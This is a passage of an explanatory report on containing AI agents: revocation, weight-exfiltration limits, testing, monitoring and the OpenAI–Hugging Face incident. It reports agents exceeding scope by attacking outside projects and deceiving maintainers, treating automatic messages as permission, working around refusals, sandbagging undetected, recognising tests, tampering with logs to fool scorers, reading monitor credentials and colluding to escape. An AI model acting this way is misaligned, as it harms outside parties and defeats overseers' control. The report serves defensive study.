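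Some of what the agent set up may have to stay. If the website runs on the agent's server, shutting the server down would take the site offline. The engineer should approve the server again before the shutdown, under an authorisation that doesn't depend on the agent's. Zhu and Wang require a fresh decision for exactly the same operation, because otherwise the old authority could continue under a new name.

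The company should also stop giving the agent new work an hour or so beforehand, so that it isn't halfway through publishing a page when its access ends. The shutdown then has six steps.

1. Stop renewal. At 22:00 the company closes the task, and the issuer refuses new tokens to the agent and its helpers.
2. Revoke. The company revokes every key and token on record and has each service block the agent's identity. If a service can't do this and checks tokens offline, a 15-minute token may work there until 22:15.
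3. Stop jobs. Using its own administrator's credential, the company ends the running session, removes the nightly schedule, cancels queued messages and shuts down any server that it hasn't approved again.
4. Delete or archive memory. The company keeps a read-only copy of the notes for its records, removes customers' data from it and deletes the working file.
5. Reconcile the inventory. A program compares the list of the agent's holdings with what the cloud provider, the mail service and the other services report.
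6. Confirm. After 22:15, the engineer tries a harmless request with each old credential and checks that the service refuses it. She also searches the logs for anything that happened after the cut-off, and repeats the inventory the next morning.

The order matters because each step prevents something from undoing the next. If the company revokes a token while renewal still works, the harness fetches another. If it stops the jobs while the agent still has its keys, a running session or a retry program can start them again, and a server that went down at 22:00 may have a replacement by 22:01. Deleting the notes before the jobs have stopped lets a job write new ones, and may also destroy the only record of something the agent created. An inventory taken before revocation can be out of date within a minute, and a credential test at 22:05 is too early to show when an offline token stopped working.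 The company also needs its own administrator's credential from the start, because if it uses the agent's key for the cleanup, revoking that key locks it out.

The company can't rely on the harness's stop button for the third step. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used open-source agent frameworks reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has no command to cancel all tasks at once, according to *Airlock* (2026), and a single cancellation may not succeed, according to A2A's documentation. In a small test by Zhu and Wang without real providers, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through after a cancellation. It also went through when the company withdrew the authority only at the issuer, but failed when the service that would have carried it out also blocked it.

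Confirming that a revocation has worked requires evidence from the services that act on the agents' calls. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent a revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four gateways that checked the agents' tool calls. They had cut one receiver off from its gateways, but both receivers stored and acknowledged the message. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 took effect. Receivers can therefore acknowledge a revocation while half of the gateways still accept the agents' calls. The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the disconnected gateways, so their share follows from the experiment's design and doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

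Zhu and Wang therefore allow three results: the authority has ended, it has not ended, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. If the mail service doesn't respond on day 30, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success. The engineer has to keep querying the service, or block the agent's route to it in the meantime.

The company should keep its record of the agent after the shutdown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent has no access, but its record still shows who owned it and what it was allowed to do. If a charge from day 29 turns up in the next bill, the engineer can use the record to trace it.

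### Agents that nobody shut down

Many companies never carry out such a sequence. Arrakis Security, which sells security for AI agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, yet kept their credentials and connections. For 44%, the last run was more than 180 days earlier. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys or tokens that never expired.

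Arrakis, a vendor, sampled its own customers, so the shares may not hold for other companies, and it benefits if the results cause alarm. Some of the agents also run only monthly or quarterly. A quarterly agent can be idle for 60 days without having been forgotten, although this doesn't explain most of the 44%.

Even when an agent is idle, others may be able to use its access. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that required no authentication. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

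Developers often grant lasting access on purpose. In a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms by the password company 1Password, 40% of developers said they gave agents access that stays live after the task ends (Help Net Security, *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 2026). A lease that a named owner has to renew would deal with both problems. If an agent runs once a quarter, the company could suspend its access between runs and restore it on the day of each run, which is safer than a 90-day lease.

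### Copies of the agent and of model weights

The website agent runs on a model that its developer hosts. If somebody copied the harness, notes and keys to another machine, the copy would still have to send every request to that developer. The company can stop it by revoking the key for the model, unless the copy has another key or can pay for one. The company should also revoke every other key that was on the machine.

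A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them and enough processors can run the model without asking its developer. Revocation works because some service refuses a credential, but a model running on someone else's machine presents no credential to its developer. The developer can't list such copies, stop them or check whether the holder has deleted them, so all the protection has to come before the copying. In Zhu and Wang's terms, the result of a shutdown would remain indeterminate for as long as a copy might exist.

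One control is to restrict who and what can read the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for companies that expect attacks by the most capable states. It requires the systems that use the weights to sit in isolated enclaves, inside a network with no outside connection. Only signed code may run there, and two people must approve critical operations. The draft classifies a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specific to that threat. The target is for companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

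The other part is a cap on outgoing data, known as egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its connections, whatever method they used. If a model's weights take up 1,000 GB and the cap is 10 GB a day, copying them all would take at least 100 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance and left none for customers. Like a daily spending limit, the cap only delays the loss, so somebody has to notice the traffic before the 100 days are over. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

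A strict cap on outgoing data can disrupt service to customers, because the model's answers leave through the same connection. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress the answers and set the cap lower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends that every message leaving a model server match an incoming request. A program on the server then can't start a transfer by itself, though an accomplice outside could still send the requests. The paper names Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits.

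Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into the hardware at the edge of each enclave, so it holds even if the software fails. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks. They concede that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible, and list the question as open.

None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights. A company can run its agent on such a model and still control the agent's keys, servers and budget, but nobody can withdraw the model itself.

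## Testing what agents can do and what they do unasked

The website agent's envelope forbids it from opening new accounts. Before the agent starts work, the company can run three kinds of test, each providing different evidence about whether this limit will hold.

- A capability test tells the agent to open an account with a dummy provider and records whether it succeeds.
- A propensity test gives the agent a job that a new account would make easier, without mentioning accounts, and records what it does.
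- An enforcement test doesn't need the model at all. An engineer's program uses the agent's credentials and network connection to attempt the registration, and records whether anything refuses it.

A good result on one of these leaves the other two open. An agent that never opens an account unasked may be perfectly able to, and an agent that can't do it today may manage after the next model upgrade. Let *a* be the chance that the agent attempts a forbidden action in a run, *c* the chance that it has the skill to complete an action it attempts, and *m* the chance that the controls miss such an attempt. The chance of a forbidden effect in one run is then

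*a* × *c* × *m*.

If *a* is 8%, *c* is 50% and *m* is 5%, the result is 0.2%, or 2,000 forbidden effects in a million runs. Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one, so rates from separate tests are rough substitutes. For example, a control that stops 95% of ordinary forbidden requests may stop a smaller share from an agent that has already been refused once and is trying another way.

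### From copying itself to breaking into a network

Early capability tests measured whether an agent could survive without its developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a pilot in 2023 on "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles. It built four simple agents from the language models of the time and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but METR warned that its tests couldn't rule out that agents would succeed in the near future.

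The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, later built a benchmark of 20 such tasks called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access afterwards. Budgets and quotas therefore guard against the steps models could already do fairly well.

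These were simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps has about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of completing all four. But if nobody notices its failures and it can start again, it has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The figures cover only models released up to October 2025.

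In a newer result from December 2026, AI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

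The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model use, less than the website agent's budget. A $200 spending cap would not have prevented that run.

Sandboxes, proxies and brokers are also software on a network, so this result is a reason to doubt that a barrier that held against last year's model will hold against this year's. It doesn't show that an agent could copy itself across the internet or break into a well-run company, because the network had no human defenders and was much simpler than most real ones, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

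One success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may only have needed better tools or more time, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging on its own initiative. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that Astra lacks a capability than it was for earlier models.

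AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. Finding that out requires a test in which nobody asks the model to replicate.

### What agents did without instructions

The clearest evidence on propensity comes from a test that AISI designed to measure capability. In July 2026 it had seven models try to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data, in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

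AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found that agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

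AISI had meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed which networks were in scope, but nobody told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Errors in some prompts also made the task look impossible to solve as intended. That may have led agents to try other methods, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

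AISI then built a test to measure the behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios in which an agent has a hard security challenge, its earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's response, so no action reached a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures count runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, even if the simulated maintainer refused it, although the article describes them all as completed attacks.

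In the ten scenarios most likely to lead Astra to act against outside targets, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49, or about 8%. The same sentence could easily be added to the website agent's instructions, but it would not guarantee that the agent stayed within scope.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the harness sent a standard message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Many harnesses send such a message to keep an agent working. In 44% of runs Astra treated the message as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automatic. A company can fix this by changing the message to state that it grants no permission, and by having software hold the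 action until a real approval is recorded.

A company cannot test whether its agent follows the rules by asking the agent about them, because a model's answers about what it should do are a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the worst July run. They stopped the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the agent continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. Six of the seven models in this experiment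 frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

### Two tests, two opposite rankings

OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, and OpenAI later built a test of whether a model would cheat on a security puzzle. It chose puzzles that were extremely hard or impossible and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, the reverse of what AISI found. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other tests.

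| Tester | Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Tries to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI | Attacks the planted system | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Makes an unauthorised transaction in an office simulation | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI | Receives a severe flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

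One possible explanation is that Astra has learned to leave forbidden shortcuts alone when they are part of an exercise, but does so less reliably in the outside world. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the effect may have carried over to the planted system. The large effect of AISI's extra sentence about scope fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Another possibility is that Astra attacked outside projects because it noticed that AISI's were simulated.

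The same kind of test can give different figures. An earlier round of AISI's testing, which OpenAI summarises, found the malicious behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 runs with explicit scope. AISI made its simulation more realistic after earlier testing, and may have counted somewhat different actions. Each figure describes one set of situations, so none of them is Astra's overall rate of rule-breaking.

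The coding simulation comes closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, had each model regenerate the last turn, and used another model to look for misconduct. Severe flags were rare, but the cases are directly relevant to the limits in an envelope. When one user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests, Astra gave the helper broader permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. In another case, Astra used a service's credential without asking. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

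In the office simulation, adding a policy to the prompt that told the model when to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI designed these situations to cause mistakes, so a real company would see far fewer. But Astra, which had the better record, still made some unauthorised payments, and the policy prevented only about a third of them.

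### When something tells the agent to stop

OpenAI tested how agents respond to two kinds of barrier. In the first test, Codex's automatic reviewer refused a request and told the model not to try anything similar. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by making much the same request again, and Astra never did. In the second test, the barrier came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the job in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%.

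Most of these situations were low-stakes, and a helpful colleague might also look for another way after an error message. The gap still matters for the website agent because most refusals it meets will come from a cloud provider or mail service, with no explanation of what they are meant to prevent.

An explicit prohibition doesn't always work in the middle of a long task either. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's summary of its own work, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They note that such an order would normally come from the system or the user, and that the model might be more likely to obey it then.

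Obeying an order to end the whole task requires more of an agent, because it has to leave the work unfinished. To test this, an engineer can run the agent in an isolated copy of the company's system, send the order at random points, including some near the end of the task, and count every tool call that the agent or its helpers start afterwards. The engineer must also check whether the order reached the model. If the harness never delivered it, the fault is in the software, as it was with the agent frameworks that Khan tested. The run then provides no evidence about the model's willingness to stop.

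A model that passes is easier to work with because it can close files properly and report what it left half done. But the company's shutdown on day 30 shouldn't depend on this.

### What 10 runs in 122 can show

AISI's July runs have a breach rate of 10/122, or 8.2%. With so few breaches, chance alone could have made the figure noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this for small counts, runs from the lower to the upper value of

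(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here *p* is 0.082 and *n* is 122, which gives about 4.5% to 14.4%.

This calculation wrongly treats all the runs as alike. AISI reports the number of runs for the two models involved. Sol's two actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine.

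| Model | Runs | Runs with a breach | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall 8.2% is an average that does not match the result for any of these models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

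The runs were not independent either. One agent left messages, accounts and files in public places, and later agents found and used them. If a first breach made the later ones likely, nine breaches contain less information than nine independent ones, and the interval should be wider than the table shows. Testers can avoid this by resetting everything between runs, which is possible in a simulation but very hard on the live internet.

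Testing can also miss rare breaches. Suppose the company runs its website agent 300 times in a test environment and sees no breach. If the true breach rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*.

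A rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 breaches in a million similar runs. An agent that runs every night for 30 days would have a 26% chance of at least one breach. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a breach, which no small firm can afford.

A study by Apollo Research, which OpenAI also reports, shows how easily a small sample can miss a rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times and found falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

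Larger samples narrow the range. Astra's 34 severe flags in 54,218 coding tasks give an interval of roughly 0.045% to 0.088%, or 450 to 880 flags in a million similar tasks. The interval accounts for chance variation in that sample, but not for mistakes by the model that assigned the flags or for differences between OpenAI's own coding work and other settings, such as a shop's website.

### Safeguards off, simplified tasks and recognised tests

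AISI switched off protections that ordinary customers have. It says the models it tested in July are not commercially available in that form, and Souly and colleagues expect that OpenAI's classifiers would have blocked much of what Astra did. So neither study measures how often a customer's agent would cause harm.

The studies measure the attempts that the safeguards would have to catch. In the formula above, they estimate *a*, while the safeguards determine *m*. The two may not be independent, because the reasoning a model uses to justify an action may also persuade whatever is checking it. Mythos 5 often claimed, on poor grounds, that the person it was attacking was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a similar incident at the company, an offline monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning appeared to justify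 it.

Simplified tests can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Zero Energy's lack of defenders made the attack easier than it would be in reality, and Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve its performance, and Engadget reports that AISI called its results a minimum. Time limits also hide some behaviour. In the September test, some runs ended before the agent could get past an early stage, so the 29.2% figure might have been higher with longer runs.

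When testing propensity, or what an agent tends to do unasked, the choice of tasks matters more than their simplicity. Testers look for hard or impossible problems because agents are more likely to break rules on them. This finds faults efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. A company should test its own agent on both ordinary overnight jobs and ones that something has made impossible, and report the rate of rule-breaking for each separately.

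The hardest objection to answer is that models may recognise a test and behave differently when they do. Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness of being tested partly explains why Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in their experiment, did better than the earlier ones.

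Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, AISI's figures would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have driven some of the behaviour. The July runs are the best evidence that such attacks still matter, because in them Mythos 5 called real people simulated and then attacked them. An agent that treats anything as permitted in a simulation is dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in one.

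Testers can make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real work. In OpenAI's coding simulation, only 9.6% of Astra's runs mentioned being evaluated. OpenAI also asked a judge model to tell a simulated run from the original, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI left out every task where either Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

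This check works only if a model that suspects it is being tested writes that suspicion in its reasoning. Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes there. When researchers told it to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. The absence of any mention of a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

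### Counting what remains possible

All these difficulties come from trying to predict what a model will choose to do. An enforcement test avoids most of them because it checks whether a control blocks an action, and the result is the same whether or not the model detects the test.

In 112 of AISI's 122 July runs (92%), the agents did nothing unsanctioned. But the network was equally open in all 122, so those runs were no better protected against an agent reaching outside systems than the other ten. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It added that in several cases the difference between failure and success had depended on human vigilance.

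This distinction can be written with three sets. Let *A* contain the effects that the principal has authorised, *R* all the effects within the agent's authority, and *O* the effects that testers observed. An agent can only do what is possible, so

*O* ∖ *A* ⊆ *R* ∖ *A*,

where *O* ∖ *A* means everything in *O* that is not in *A*. The unauthorised effects that testers saw are a part, perhaps a very small part, of those that remain possible. This is why Zhou and Zhang want evaluators to count both. *O* ∖ *A* can be empty because the agent was well behaved, because its tasks were easy or because the test was short. *R* ∖ *A* shrinks only when somebody removes access.

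Suppose the website agent completes 30 trial nights without doing anything it shouldn't. The engineer then uses its credentials to try eight forbidden actions herself on a test copy, and three succeed: registering a free account, emailing an address outside the company and starting a server in a second region. The company should report that it observed no unauthorised effects in the trial and that three of the eight forbidden actions were still possible. After the engineer narrows the mail permission and blocks the other two actions, she repeats all eight attempts and runs some ordinary tasks to check that the agent can still do its job.

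This method is limited because the engineer can test only the routes she thinks of. She can improve her list by starting from what the provider says each credential permits, rather than from the tasks she has in mind, and trying everything the envelope doesn't authorise. Zhu and Wang's 40 unsafe traces have the same limitation.

Some routes are open only to agents skilled enough to find them, so *R* can grow even when the company changes only the model. The same simulated network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in every run but failed to stop either Astra model in any completed run. A company that relies on a barrier should therefore also test it by telling the strongest model it can obtain to get past the barrier in an isolated copy.

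The engineer should check that copy too, because even specialists can build a test environment with more access than they planned, as AISI's set-up error in Zero Energy shows. Mathur reports that AISI ran every Zero Energy evaluation with the internet off, so the error gave the models more access to a simulated company but not to a real one. Before she puts a model in the copy, the engineer should likewise confirm with a plain network request that the copy can't reach the outside world. She should repeat the enforcement tests whenever the company changes the model, adds a tool or issues a new credential, because each of these can allow something that was blocked in the last test.

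## Detecting a breach and responding to it

Enforcement tests cover only the routes somebody thought of, so a company also needs a way to notice when its agent has exceeded its limits. Suppose the website agent is updating a product page on the night of day 21 and finds a supplier's access key in an old file. It uses the key to fetch the supplier's current prices. The key also gives access to the supplier's customer list, which the agent reads.

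| Step | What someone has to do | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record what happened | The proxy records a connection to the supplier at 02:10 with a key that the company never issued |
| Alert | Flag what needs attention | A rule flags every unknown key |
| Triage | Judge whether the alert is real, how serious it is and whether the activity is continuing | The engineer on call sees that the session is still running |
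| Attribution | Connect the activity to an agent and a responsible person | The session number leads to the website agent and its owner |
| Containment | Stop the activity and keep the evidence | The engineer ends the session, blocks the supplier's address and copies the logs |
| Notice | Tell those affected | The company tells the supplier which key the agent used and what it read |

The agent can go on causing harm until containment takes effect. If its first forbidden action comes at time *t*₀, the alert at *t*₁, the decision to stop it at *t*₂ and the actual stop at *t*₃, it has

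*t*₃ − *t*₀ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂).

Suppose an alert comes five minutes after a breach, but the engineer sleeps through it and doesn't decide to stop the agent until eight hours later. Stopping it takes another five minutes. At one action every ten seconds, the agent takes 2,940 actions before it stops. Sending the alert twice as fast would have prevented 15 of them, while waking the engineer would have prevented nearly all.

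### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their intended environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that its customers' models have. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI's technical report and a summary from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

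| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving one another messages in an internal service. Late in the month, an internal team notices this and sees agents with internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows a breakdown of the internal service. Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, take the service offline and revoke credentials |
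| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | The agents intrude into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A third alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not know about its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

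OpenAI's account shows two failures of control. The first is that OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the internal service. This caused the same problems as an agent borrowing its engineer's login, and it also gave agents that were supposed to work separately a common place to write. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads only after the second alert.

Warnings also failed to reach the people who could stop the run. Another team in the company had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about it or understand its significance. They repaired the service, and the evaluations restarted two days later. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet.

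OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team naturally closes any vulnerability it finds, which is enough if the vulnerability was the cause. Here, though, the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another way out.

Warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, and the on-call staff on 27 June may have been handling many similar alerts. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary says "should have". Outsiders can't easily judge which is right. The only independent investigators, two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation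 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the two earlier alerts and the company's response.

The intrusion began on a weekend, and all three alerts also came on a weekend. That may be chance, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Records the agent cannot change

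An agent that runs with its user's full rights can edit any log on its own machine. Even a well-behaved agent might delete one to free disk space. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents in the OpenAI case tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the evaluation's automatic scorer accept answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Investigators could read the records later, but nobody had acted on them in time.

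The monitoring system needs the same protection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Depending on what these credentials permit, someone holding them might be able to turn sensors off or send false data. Such credentials should be stored in an account that no agent's workload can reach.

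For the website agent, the harness, the proxy and the cloud provider can each send their records to storage in a separate account. The credential they use for this should allow them to add entries but not to change or delete any. The company can make later changes visible by chaining the records with a hash function *H*. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record, its code is

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Each code depends on the one before it, so if someone changes record 40, code 40 and all later codes stop matching. An intruder who controls the whole file could recompute them. To catch this, the company copies the newest code to another system every few minutes, so a rewritten file will no longer produce the copied code.

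The chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, and it can't reveal an action that no component recorded. Missing records therefore need a separate alert. If the harness sends at least one record a minute during a session, ten minutes without one may mean the program has crashed or someone has cut the connection to the log.

### Deciding which alerts need a person

A company that logs everything will have far more records than people can read. On 29 October, OpenAI described how it now sorts them. Diario TI's *OpenAI* sets out four layers, which use little computing power at first and more as the suspicion grows:

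1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

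OpenAI is still studying whether the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. Suppose the classifiers miss some new behaviour completely. If it occurs *n* times and the sampling is independent, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one instance is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A random 5% sample of the items that the classifiers don't flag has a 5% chance of including a breach that occurs once. The chance of including at least one instance rises to 51% if the breach occurs 14 times and 90% if it occurs 45 times. The sample is therefore likely to pick up something that hundreds of agents are doing, but will probably miss one agent that uses a key it has found once. If the classifiers flagged 20,000 of a million items, the sample would also give the reviewer another 49,000 to check.

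OpenAI now also expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the on-call staff had traced the alert to real activity by agents, so they would have had to pause the run if the rule had existed and the alert had been classed as severe enough. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A restart rule might have mattered more on 7 July, when the evaluations resumed before anyone in charge had understood the messages.

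Such a rule stops some harmless work. If a company had 20 severe alerts a week and staff could not clear a quarter of them in time, five runs would pause every week, and staff might start to dismiss alerts to keep work moving. A pause would set the website agent back by at most a night's work. The company could let software suspend the agent immediately after an alert that has few innocent explanations, such as the use of an unknown key, and leave other alerts until morning.

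OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would detect new kinds.

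A real case from September is better evidence, though it also comes from OpenAI. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

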